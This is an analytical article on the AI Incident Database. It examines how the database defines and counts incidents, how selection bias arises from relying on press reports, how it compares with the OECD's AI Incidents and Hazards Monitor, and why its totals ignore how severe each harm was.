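# Criticisms of the AI Incident Database: media bias, coverage gaps and severity

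## How the AI Incident Database works and what it counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online catalogue of events in which artificial intelligence allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Its records include car crashes under driver-assistance software, court filings with invented citations, and scams that use cloned voices. Anyone may search it, download it or submit material to it. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative ("the Collaborative") maintains it. Journalists, researchers and policymakers cite its records and yearly totals as evidence of AI's real-world effects, so it matters how an event becomes a record and what one record represents.

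Sean McGregor, an engineer, began the project in late 2018 with aviation as his model, and the database opened to the public in November 2020. Airlines and regulators archive and study accidents, which is partly why flying became very safe, but companies that built AI kept repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he worked first with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, and later through the Collaborative, which was founded to look after the database.

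The aviation model never fitted completely, because American law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and no such duty covered AI. The founders turned to press reports instead. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled the first records. Yoon started with links that two earlier collectors had gathered, drew search terms from them, and read whatever looked relevant on the first three pages of Google results.

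### From news article to numbered record

Editors now work from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version dates from October 1, 2026. It uses the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper runs the story. A reader fills in a web form with the article's address, title, author, date and full text, marks it as evidence of an incident or of an issue, and either enters the number of an existing incident or leaves that field blank. An editor searches the existing records for the company, the place and the system. If none fits, the editor opens a new numbered incident, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. When a regulator opens an inquiry months later, its notice is added to the same record. *AI Incident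 Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a similar case, Incident 1543, among the additions of mid-2026. A Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

The database defines four terms. A *report* is a source document, usually a news article. An *incident* is the editors' account of one event, and it may have one report or more than twenty. An *issue* is a possible harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected. For example, research has shown that small changes to a street sign can fool an image classifier, and this vulnerability is an issue until it contributes to a real event. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harms.

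### The test for inclusion

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The current manual adds that the harm may fall on people, property or the environment. The definition includes the word "alleged" because editors record what public sources assert and do not rule on whether it is true. Editors apply the definition by asking five questions.

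1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system took part, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did a person, institution or other interest suffer harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors answer the third question with the "but-for" test. They imagine the same situation without the AI system and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way. If it would, they leave the event out. For example, if a company's AI programme leaks employee records through ordinary, badly set access controls, the leak fails the test because AI was the purpose of the programme but played no part in the leak. The system does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one, and it does not have to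 malfunction. Fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool passes the test even though the tool worked as its makers intended.

Editors count an event as a near harm only if the system set off a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system interrupted it. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm and therefore an incident, but it usually is not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because that safeguard is built in. If a bank employee stops a customer from wiring money to a scammer using a cloned voice, that is also a near harm, provided that a source documents both the attempt and the intervention. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is normally a product error or an issue, as is an invented legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft. If the lawyer files the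 citation in court, it becomes an incident, dated to the day of filing.

These rulings are sensible for a catalogue of harm, but they mean that one of two identical robot malfunctions can count as an incident while the other doesn't, depending on who stopped the machine. An engineer who wants to learn from every failure, as people in aviation do, would want both recorded.

The but-for test can also keep a well-documented practice from being counted as an incident. By late 2022 the database had received at least nine articles about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. McGregor and colleagues decided to hold them back until they knew of a misidentification. They considered treating the system's existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment, but noted that Palestinians might argue that human guards would cause much the same harms without the cameras. Cases like this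 persuaded them to create the "issues" category, which keeps such material in the database even when it doesn't qualify as an incident.

### Are the definitions too loose?

Critics say that these terms leave too much to the judgment of the person applying them. Harm has no strict definition. Atherton and McGregor list types of harm, from physical injury to reputational, political and environmental damage, but leave the editor to decide which consequences matter and which are mere friction. In a 2022 blog post on the definitions, McGregor and colleagues wrote that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that the criteria are met. Inclusion therefore depends partly on how a journalist or plaintiff framed the story.

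Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AIID and AIAAIC, a separate catalogue of AI incidents and controversies, and concluded that the field does not decide consistently what counts as an incident. They named three listed cases that may not qualify: Adobe's training of its Firefly image generator on competitors' images, OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train GPT-4, and scientific journals' publication of papers with AI-written introductions. All three come from AIAAIC, so they are not evidence of errors in the AIID. The AIID's present rules would probably exclude the first two, because collecting data for AI training does not by itself implicate an AI system in a harm. The third is closer to what the AIID's editors accept, such as Incident 1512, in which two Australian newspapers removed an opinion article after undisclosed use of Microsoft's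 Copilot.

Agarwal and Nene establish that inconsistency arises in both catalogues because people review submissions by hand, and their judgement varies with their background and skill. Agarwal and Nene recommended regular audits to check, among other things, that listed incidents meet the stated criteria. The 2026 manual does set priorities for audits, but these cover duplicate names, weak dates, overconfident titles and outdated vocabulary, not whether inclusion decisions are consistent.

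*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues including McGregor (2026), provides better evidence about the AIID itself. The team used a language model to find records about chatbots that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users, and then read the matches. Twelve AIID records for 2025 fitted. Six described individual people. Of the other six, three described safety tests in which researchers had drawn out bad answers, and three were composites, including a warning from the American Psychological Association and a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The manual now presumes against both test results that stay inside testing and aggregate claims that describe no bounded episode, but these records predate its second version. Twelve records on one topic are also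 a small sample.

### One record for thousands of families

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, reviews the more than 750 incidents then on file for cases that were hard to fit their method. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was hard to fit in several ways. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of an algorithm that, according to the AI Incident Database's *Dutch families* page, treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) puts the number of falsely accused parents and caregivers in the tens of thousands. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The database records all of this as one incident, Incident 101.

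Nobody can say exactly when the harm in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* began, because it is unclear when the authority introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm. The harm has no clear end either. Families fell into severe financial trouble, and many children went into foster care. The record still needs a single date, which is given as September 1, 2018. Yet one article attached to the record dates the false accusations from 2013, and another opens with a mother who received her letter in 2012. Under the manual's present rule, an ongoing episode takes the date on which harm first occurred, but a chart of incidents by year places this one in 2018, at least five years after the harm started.

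Paeth and colleagues saw a tension between recording the scandal as one umbrella incident and recording a separate incident for each family. The articles on file give figures of more than 20,000 parents and of 26,000 families. Creating 20,000 separate records would add more than thirteen times as many incidents as the whole database held in spring 2026. The scandal currently counts as one incident, the same as a single misleading video. It is also unclear what that one record covers, since two of its six reports are about a different algorithm, which the city of Rotterdam used to pick welfare recipients for investigation.

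It is also hard to decide what counts as one incident when a system repeats an error and no single scandal links the cases. A translation system can make the same biased error for any number of users, and a chatbot with millions of users will mislead thousands of them even if it rarely invents facts. Car crashes should be easier to separate, but investigators sometimes group them without the technical detail needed to distinguish them. Incident 711, for example, is a federal inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

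Some harms affect a whole society but may be invisible in any one person's life. Incident 348 records a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos alleging election fraud to users who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether any individual viewer had suffered harm, but explained that the AIID chooses to include such cases. Under the stricter 2026 manual, a statistical disparity without identifiable events is an issue until someone can break it down into specific incidents. Incident 348 looks doubtful under that rule. The manual governs new and actively revised records but leaves older ones to planned clean-up projects, so the database holds decisions made under different standards.

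Recent incidents also vary widely in scale. Incident 1485 covers one woman in Guelph, Ontario, who lost $14,000 to a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. Incident 1486 covers an investment-scam network that operated across 15,500 web domains. Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users counts as one incident, while AI-made airport videos from Kosovo count as two, one for clips in which emigrants support the politician Albin Kurti and one for clips in which they oppose him. Each of these choices is defensible, but together they mean that the total number of incidents has no fixed unit.

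### A second catalogue and a different total

A database's definitions and procedures strongly affect its total. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the other large catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In spring 2026, by Mengesha and colleagues' count, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. AIM held 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many, and 5,312 hazards.

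Different definitions account for some of the gap. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Its list of harms includes breaches of intellectual property law, so disputes over training data that the AIID would reject could count as OECD incidents. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and this changes how near misses are classified. An attempted fraud that a bank employee interrupts is an incident in the AIID, but the OECD would class it as a hazard if it caused no actual harm.

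Procedure probably matters more. Software, rather than an editor, creates each AIM record. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI sort the AI-related clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. As a check, they then classify the individual articles, and AIM uses the majority label. Another model writes the summary. The software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and a model determines whether to merge them.

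AIM can count one incident several times because it gathers articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to end up as a separate event. News about serious harm often continues for much longer. A death makes the news, the family sues months later, a court rules the following year, and each round of articles can produce a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues ran their self-harm question on AIM, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. Chatbot suicides attract lawsuits and commentary, so this inflation is probably worse than average, but it shows that repeats can make up a large part of AIM's lead.

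Both catalogues have grown since. By September 2026 the OECD's site showed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards combined. The AIID added 148 incident numbers between May and July, reaching 1618, and its *Chatbot developers* page has since listed Incident 1783. The true total may be slightly lower than that ID number, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records.

### Do the Collaborative's changes make counts comparable?

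McGregor and colleagues proposed the categories of issue and variant in 2022, when they had more than 300 incidents on file and a backlog of submissions that fitted no existing category. They took the idea of an issue from computer security, where specialists list a known weakness in a program separately from any break-in that exploits it. Issues help with comparison because they keep forecasts and laboratory findings out of the incident total and correspond roughly to what the OECD calls hazards. Paeth and colleagues said they intended to harmonise the two.

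The editors introduced variants because they expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically, and a small staff could not investigate every repetition. In the checkpoint example, the first misidentification of a Palestinian would be an incident, and each later one would be a variant, identified by the original incident's number and a variant number. According to the page for Incident 101, variants are listed under the first similar incident and are not separate incidents in the index, so they do not add to the headline count. Variants also do not need an outside source.

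Editors do not apply this rule strictly. If they did, the total would be closer to a count of distinct kinds of failure than a count of events. The manual lets them open a new incident whenever a merger would hide distinct people, places or consequences. Incident 1535 concerns ChatGPT conversations before a suicide in Montreal, and Incident 1783 concerns ChatGPT conversations before a suicide in Lebanon. Under a literal reading of the rule, the second might be a variant of the first, but each has its own number. The count is also skewed because variant status requires the same system, and the manual advises against it when the system in either event is unknown. Scams with unnamed voice-cloning tools will therefore tend to get a new number each time, while repeated failures of one named product can be recorded as a single incident.

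The 2026 rules on campaigns have the opposite effect. A coordinated operation with common actors, tools, targets and aims may be one incident. An episode within it may also have its own record if it has a date, victim or consequence that someone might look up, and the same article may support both records. The database already held broad records of Russian disinformation about Ukraine alongside a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link such records as related incidents, and not to open one for every post or image. Separate records make particular events easier to find, but they also mean that a count of records can include one deepfake twice, once by itself and once within its campaign, unless the analyst follows the links and removes the overlap by hand.

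## Which harms reach the database and which are missed

Even if every record in the AIID covered exactly one event, the total would not measure AI harm, because most harms never get a record. The database is built from public reports, so it captures some kinds of event far more readily than others. This selection bias can mislead analysts about which harms are common and which are rare. If the database instead captured one in ten harms of every kind, analysts could still use it to learn which kinds are common.

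### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an event must pass.

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
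5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

The editors' five-question test for inclusion is the last of six filters a harm must pass to enter the database. Because the filters work in sequence, modest differences at each one multiply. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but suppose, using invented numbers, that two kinds of harm each happen 1,000 times. If 90% of the first kind pass each filter, about 530 (53%) reach the database. If 50% of the second kind pass each filter, about 16 (1.6%) do. The database would then show the first kind as more than thirty times as frequent, even though the two are equally common.

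Mengesha and colleagues describe one incident that is likely to enter the database and one that is likely to be missed. In the first, an American chatbot gives a shocking reply that spreads on social media until the company issues a public statement. Anyone can see the harm and the product responsible, and the statement leaves a record in English. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Each rejected applicant sees only a refusal, and none can afford to pursue a case alone. No journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Cases of algorithmic bias revealed by lawsuits fall between these two extremes, as do terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for security reasons.

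*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents, of which the companies themselves reported 33, or 1.7%. The filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. All these incidents were already public, and the law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so the figures do not measure how many harms stay hidden. They do suggest that a database that relied on companies to come forward would contain very few incidents, especially of diffuse harms.

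Reporting laws have not filled this gap, so the AIID still depends mainly on the press. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that have no duty to publish them. California's law applies to only a few frontier developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Reports under that law are not disclosed to the public either.

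### News and language

To measure selection bias, a researcher needs to compare the database with an independent count of the same harms. Such counts are rare, although California's collision records provide one for self-driving cars. The studies below had no independent count, so they describe the AIID's contents or give reasons to expect bias without establishing how large it is.

The most direct evidence comes from Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and described its sources as almost exclusively English-language media. They gave no breakdown by language, and an article in English may describe an event anywhere. Incident 610, for example, concerns fake nude images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, and Incident 901 concerns a Frenchwoman who lost $850,000 to scammers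 posing as Brad Pitt. Both stories were startling enough to attract coverage in English. A dull administrative error in either country would have been less likely to do so.

Richards and colleagues also point out that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of published stories. In 35% of the incidents, at least one of 16 large technology companies had built or used the system. That share might be due to press interest in famous firms or to the size of those firms, whose products reach billions of people.

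In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, published on the Collaborative's blog, three George Washington University students used software to group the database's news reports by topic (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024). Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Reports about robots then declined, while broader social problems such as predictive policing received more coverage, and coverage of generative AI surged in 2023. The students interpreted the decline in robot reports as a shift in journalists' attention. They may be right, but robot accidents may also have become rarer, and ruling that out would require a separate count of them. The students were more definite about 2022, when the database took in fewer reports. They attributed the dip to a limitation in data collection, acknowledging that the way the database gathers reports can affect its totals.

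Coverage also varies by country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to extract harmful effects of AI from 12,385 news articles published in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. In the United States, these risks appeared in 25.7% of articles from outlets rated right-wing and 40.2% of articles from outlets rated right of centre. Risks from people's interaction with AI, such as overreliance, got the least coverage overall.

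A database that draws on the press will probably inherit such differences. Allaham and colleagues studied general news, not the AIID's records, so their results make bias in the AIID plausible but don't measure it. Because they chose only articles in English, they also cannot show what the database misses by relying on that language.

Harm to workers is a good test of the AIID's coverage, because much of it happens inside companies. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined the 721 incidents that the AIID held in August 2024. The database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of the reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", then sorted the matches by hand. This left 57 incidents. That number does not prove that the AIID misses most harm to labour, because there was no outside count of workplace harms to compare it with,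 and Ledford had excluded some related material, such as errors in unemployment benefits.

The study is better evidence that labour cases are hard to find than that they are missing. Searching for "scheduling" turned up six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" turned up 33, of which 11 were relevant. Articles about the same incident also differed in whether they treated it as a labour story. Ledford concluded that neither the AIID nor the OECD's monitor could support comprehensive policy on protecting workers.

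The AIID may have a gap in its coverage of incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 such incidents, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so an event in two catalogues appears under just one of them, and the AIID may hold more than 47 of these incidents. The OECD's total may also be inflated, because its software can split one story into several entries. Even so, the difference is large enough to make the AIID alone a poor source for studying harm to children.

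### A few people supply most of the reports

Which harms reach the AIID depends on a small group of submitters. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's submissions by spring 2026 (4,932 of 5,866). The rest came from an unknown number of anonymous people. Richards and colleagues found that, among the named contributors, a handful had each sent in hundreds of reports while most had sent in one, and that the most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

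Most contributors told the AIID that they submit articles about incidents when they come across them. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to follow foreign news. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what a few dozen people happen to read and care about. Richards and colleagues suspected this influence when they found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. A small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on police technology, so the cluster may reflect the editors' interests as well as the product's record.

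The number of reports attached to an incident is a poor guide to public attention. The database's designers expected this number, which ranges from 1 to 58, to show how much interest an incident attracted, but one prolific submitter often supplies most of the articles. One such submitter told Richards and colleagues that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or time ran out. An incident may therefore have twenty reports instead of two because its submitter was more diligent, even if it had no more readers.

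### Too little detail for engineers

Other critics are less concerned with missing incidents than with how little can be learned from those in the database. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the information fields in the AIID with those in two other catalogues. They found that such catalogues tended to record an incident's location and sector but lacked critical information about causes, impacts and responses.

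They argued that finding the cause of a failure may require the system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, or the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Engineers also need a log of data changes and retraining, because an AI system can change between failures. News reports almost never contain this information. The AIID's Incident 319 records that a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Indiana and that a woman died. An engineer at another carmaker can learn from this record that such a crash is possible, but not why the software failed to react.

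Richards and colleagues cite as an exception the work of the researcher Carl Macrae, who in 2022 used public documents to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published their findings on the crash, which seldom happens with other kinds of AI incident.

In slides for a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Turri (2026, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*) proposed a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials could validate and investigate. Turri also wanted an anonymous channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of reprisal. A volunteer archive of news such as the AIID cannot provide either, though the slides do not single it out.

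The Collaborative had tried to get this detail directly from companies. In December 2022 it added a form where an organisation involved in an incident could give its own account. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, wrote that the idea came from computer security, where firms publish what they learn from attacks, and promised that the website would praise companies that took part. A response required an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for building or using the system.

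The form for companies to submit responses has largely failed. When Richards and colleagues examined the database, editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, spread over 48 incidents, but 97% of them did not meet the definition. (The preprint gives the total once as 64 and once as 163, but only 163 is consistent with 97%.) Some of the mistagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. Others were remarks that a reporter or regulator had obtained from the company, often blaming someone else. Only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler. Even these five lacked the technical detail that engineers would need, and none of the 163 seemed to have come directly from a company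 through the form.

Atherton and McGregor now define a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including a court order, a refund or an investigation. This definition suits the material editors find. It also means that a tagged response doesn't have to include any explanation from the company.

### A record of how society reacts

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID falls short as a tool for engineers, but argue that it is valuable for studying how people respond to AI incidents. News reports cover these responses much better than they cover the software. Incident 597, for example, concerns AI-generated nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Its reports describe parents who wrote to one another to demand action, a police inquiry that had no images to work with, a student who founded a charity, and members of Congress who reintroduced a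 bill. A researcher can use these reports to trace how harm to individuals led to proposed legislation.

Richards and colleagues also compared incidents with tagged responses to the database as a whole. One organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand new laws most strongly when they have nobody to hold to account.

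The argument is convincing for single, well-documented episodes such as Westfield. The percentages are weaker evidence because they rest on 48 incidents and on tags that editors applied inconsistently. If no response is on file, the company may have said nothing, or it may have made a statement that no contributor submitted. Selection bias therefore affects the study of reactions as well as harms. Richards and colleagues caution that the patterns they found may not hold for AI incidents in general.

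### What the Collaborative has done about coverage

The Collaborative acknowledges that its coverage is uneven. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that the database probably overrepresents rich countries, well-known firms and dramatic events, and that it leans towards English-language sources. They expect it to underrepresent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that occur through routine administration. They also warn against treating a lack of records as evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents.

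They advise editors to search local outlets, regulators' notices and non-English terms when feasible, and to prefer a court filing or an official investigation to a news story if the public can read and understand it. McGregor lists multilingual reporting tools among the project's achievements, but gives no figures on how much they have changed the mix of sources. Better searching and translation can help editors find more harms, but only those that someone noticed and reported.

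Recording the harms that the database misses would take help from organisations with inside knowledge. In a June 2026 essay, McGregor explains why that help has not come. He had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own catalogues. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a plaintiff's lawyers can demand a frank written account of a harm in court. This risk became clearer in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

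Governments find it much harder to win political support for collecting evidence of harmful products than for sharing information about security flaws. Few people object to sharing security information because it helps both companies and the public, whereas evidence of harmful products increases the legal exposure of powerful firms. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and broaden their scope later. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements.

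McGregor's explanation is plausible and draws on years of trying to obtain such data, but he supports it with legal reasoning and examples rather than a survey of companies. His remedy would also delay coverage of some harms. A government that starts with security will learn about hacked chatbots well before it learns about biased credit models, whose harms are already among the least likely to reach the database.

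### Estimating the missing cases

Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from both of two incomplete lists. Suppose one list contains 200 incidents, a second contains 300, and 100 appear on both. The first list contains a third of the incidents on the second. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the true total is about 600. Together the lists include 400 different incidents, so about 200 are missing from both.

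The calculation works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and the OECD's monitor have substantially overlapping sources, which breaks this condition. Widely reported events tend to enter both catalogues, while events that no newspaper covered tend to enter neither. In the example, shared sources might raise the overlap from 100 incidents to 150. The first list would then appear to contain half of all incidents, and the estimated total would fall to 400 even though the number of harms had not changed.

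Comparing the two catalogues would therefore give too low an estimate, and the error would be largest for the harms that journalists ignore. A list from outside the news, such as insurance claims or complaints to a regulator, would be a better comparison for the AIID.

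## Severity: why very different harms count the same

The AIID's total counts every incident equally, whatever its severity. For example, it increases by one when a lawyer files a brief containing citations that a chatbot invented, even if the lawyer then corrects it. It also increases by one when a driver dies in a crash while driver-assistance software is steering the car. The total therefore doesn't show how bad a harm was, how many people it reached, or how certain it is that the harm happened as described.

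### How the choice of weight decides the trend

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the database gains 100 minor incidents and one death in year A, and 60 minor incidents and five deaths in year B. The unweighted count falls from 101 to 65, a drop of more than a third. If an analyst instead treats one death as equal to *w* minor incidents, year A scores 100 + *w* and year B scores 60 + 5*w*. Year B is then worse whenever a death counts for more than 10 minor incidents.

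| Weight of one death | Year A | Year B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 101 | 65 | Falls |
| 5 | 105 | 85 | Falls |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | Flat |
| 20 | 120 | 160 | Rises |
| 100 | 200 | 560 | Rises |

Most people would call year B worse, because few would trade a life for ten corrected court filings. They could still disagree about how much worse. The total rises by a third if a death has a weight of 20, and nearly triples if it has a weight of 100. An unweighted count also involves a choice of weight, because it gives a death a weight of one, the same as a court filing.

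An analyst can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the two kinds of incident separately: minor incidents fell from 100 to 60, and deaths rose from one to five. But each record must then have a label that distinguishes a death from a minor harm.

### How many harms one record can contain

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how far the number of AIID records can differ from the number of harms. They used a language model to estimate a range for the number of harms in each matching record. For 2024, the study found two records and two harms, both suicides. For 2025, it found 12 records with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

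Nearly all of the 2025 figure comes from two composite records. One concerns OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerns an assessment of chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Without composites, the two measures are much closer, since the three remaining 2025 cases from the OECD's monitor contained four harms.

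These thousands of harms are conversations, not deaths. A conversation that preceded a suicide and a bad answer to a researcher's test question each count once, so the estimate reflects the number of harms but not their severity. The estimate is also very rough, because the top of its range is eleven times the bottom, and the number of users who show signs of suicidal thinking is not the number who received a harmful reply. Mengesha and colleagues compared the model's choice of matching records with those of a human panel, and the results were within the range of human disagreement. The test did not check the harm counts, and they acknowledge that it was too small to have much statistical meaning.

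The opposite mistake is to treat scale as harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a chatbot outage that thousands of users report. Editors should leave it out of the database unless it had a documented serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

### Allegations and findings count equally

Editors use wording to show how certain a claim is. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a title includes "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a claim rests on a pending lawsuit, and states the violation directly once a court or regulator has found one. If a company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing remains alleged. Incident counts don't reflect these distinctions. Editors may reclassify or remove an incident if later reporting undermines a central claim, for instance by exposing a forged forensic report, but until then it counts as much as one that a court has confirmed.

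### Why the threshold for harm is low

Atherton and McGregor reject limiting the database to serious incidents, although this would make its incidents more alike. They accept a corrected filing, an unjustified account suspension, brief damage to a reputation or a narrowly avoided collision. They also tell editors not to admit every software defect. An event qualifies if it had a documented adverse consequence "that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction".

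*AI Incident Collection*, by Frase and Dixon, gives a fuller argument for recording small harms. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They argue that reports of frequent minor problems encourage companies to take preventive measures, while reports of rare severe events help people understand how such events happen.

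This is a good reason to keep minor incidents in the database. A fabricated citation that a lawyer corrects in time may have exactly the same cause as one that loses a client the case. But minor incidents should still be labelled as minor, and Frase and Dixon themselves want reporting rules to vary with severity and the number of people affected. A death, for example, might require a quick first report with basic details and a fuller analysis later.

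### Would a severity score be reliable?

Paeth and colleagues describe problems that would affect any attempt to add severity scores to the database, though they do not oppose such scores. Editors who work from public sources often cannot learn how many people an incident harmed. Sometimes nobody can, because the operator kept poor logs or the logs were destroyed, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. With intangible harms, it can be impossible to tell whether harm definitely occurred or only might have.

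People who read the same reports also reach different conclusions. CSET found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among its annotators but did not end it, partly because they brought different cultural and personal experiences. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, describe a Scottish football club whose AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so failed to broadcast the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, and therefore harm.

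These are strong objections to a precise score, but weaker ones to a coarse scale. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) has only three levels for actual harm: incident, serious incident and disaster. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm, so the most important distinction in the invented example is also the easiest to make.

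An incident can also be scored when facts are missing, provided that the score can show uncertainty. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the AIID already hosts, describes the technical causes of incidents and marks each label as known or potential. It also stores the relevant source passage and the annotator's reasoning, so that others can revise the label later. It covered 188 incidents in 2024. An editor could label severity the same way, for example as "known: financial loss; potential: serious injury".

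Intangible harms remain the hardest to rate. Many records of disinformation or biased treatment would probably be marked "unclear", which a careless analyst might read as "minor".

### CSET rated severity and then stopped

CSET's first taxonomy for the AIID, created in 2021, included a rating for overall severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows the results for 100 incidents: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. "Negligible" meant a minor inconvenience or expense that was easy to remedy. The annotators therefore judged that nearly half of these incidents did very little damage, but each adds as much to the total as a severe one. The sample is small and old, so the proportions may be different now.

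The severity rating was also flawed. An incident counted as "severe" if a few people died or suffered grave injuries, if they almost did, or if the event significantly disrupted political or financial interests across a region. The label therefore combined actual harm, near harm and scale. The ratings were also not fully consistent. Annotators marked eight incidents as having cost lives but rated only six as severe. At most one other can have received the top rating, "critical", so at least one fatal incident must have had a lower rating, an unclear one or none.

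The second edition, which Hoffmann and Frase introduced in July 2023, has no overall severity rating. It separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly. Tangible harm includes physical injury as minor as scraped skin, financial loss and damage to property. The intangible harms CSET recorded were harmful content, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The Dutch benefits scandal involved both kinds, since families fell into debt and the algorithm treated immigrants differently.

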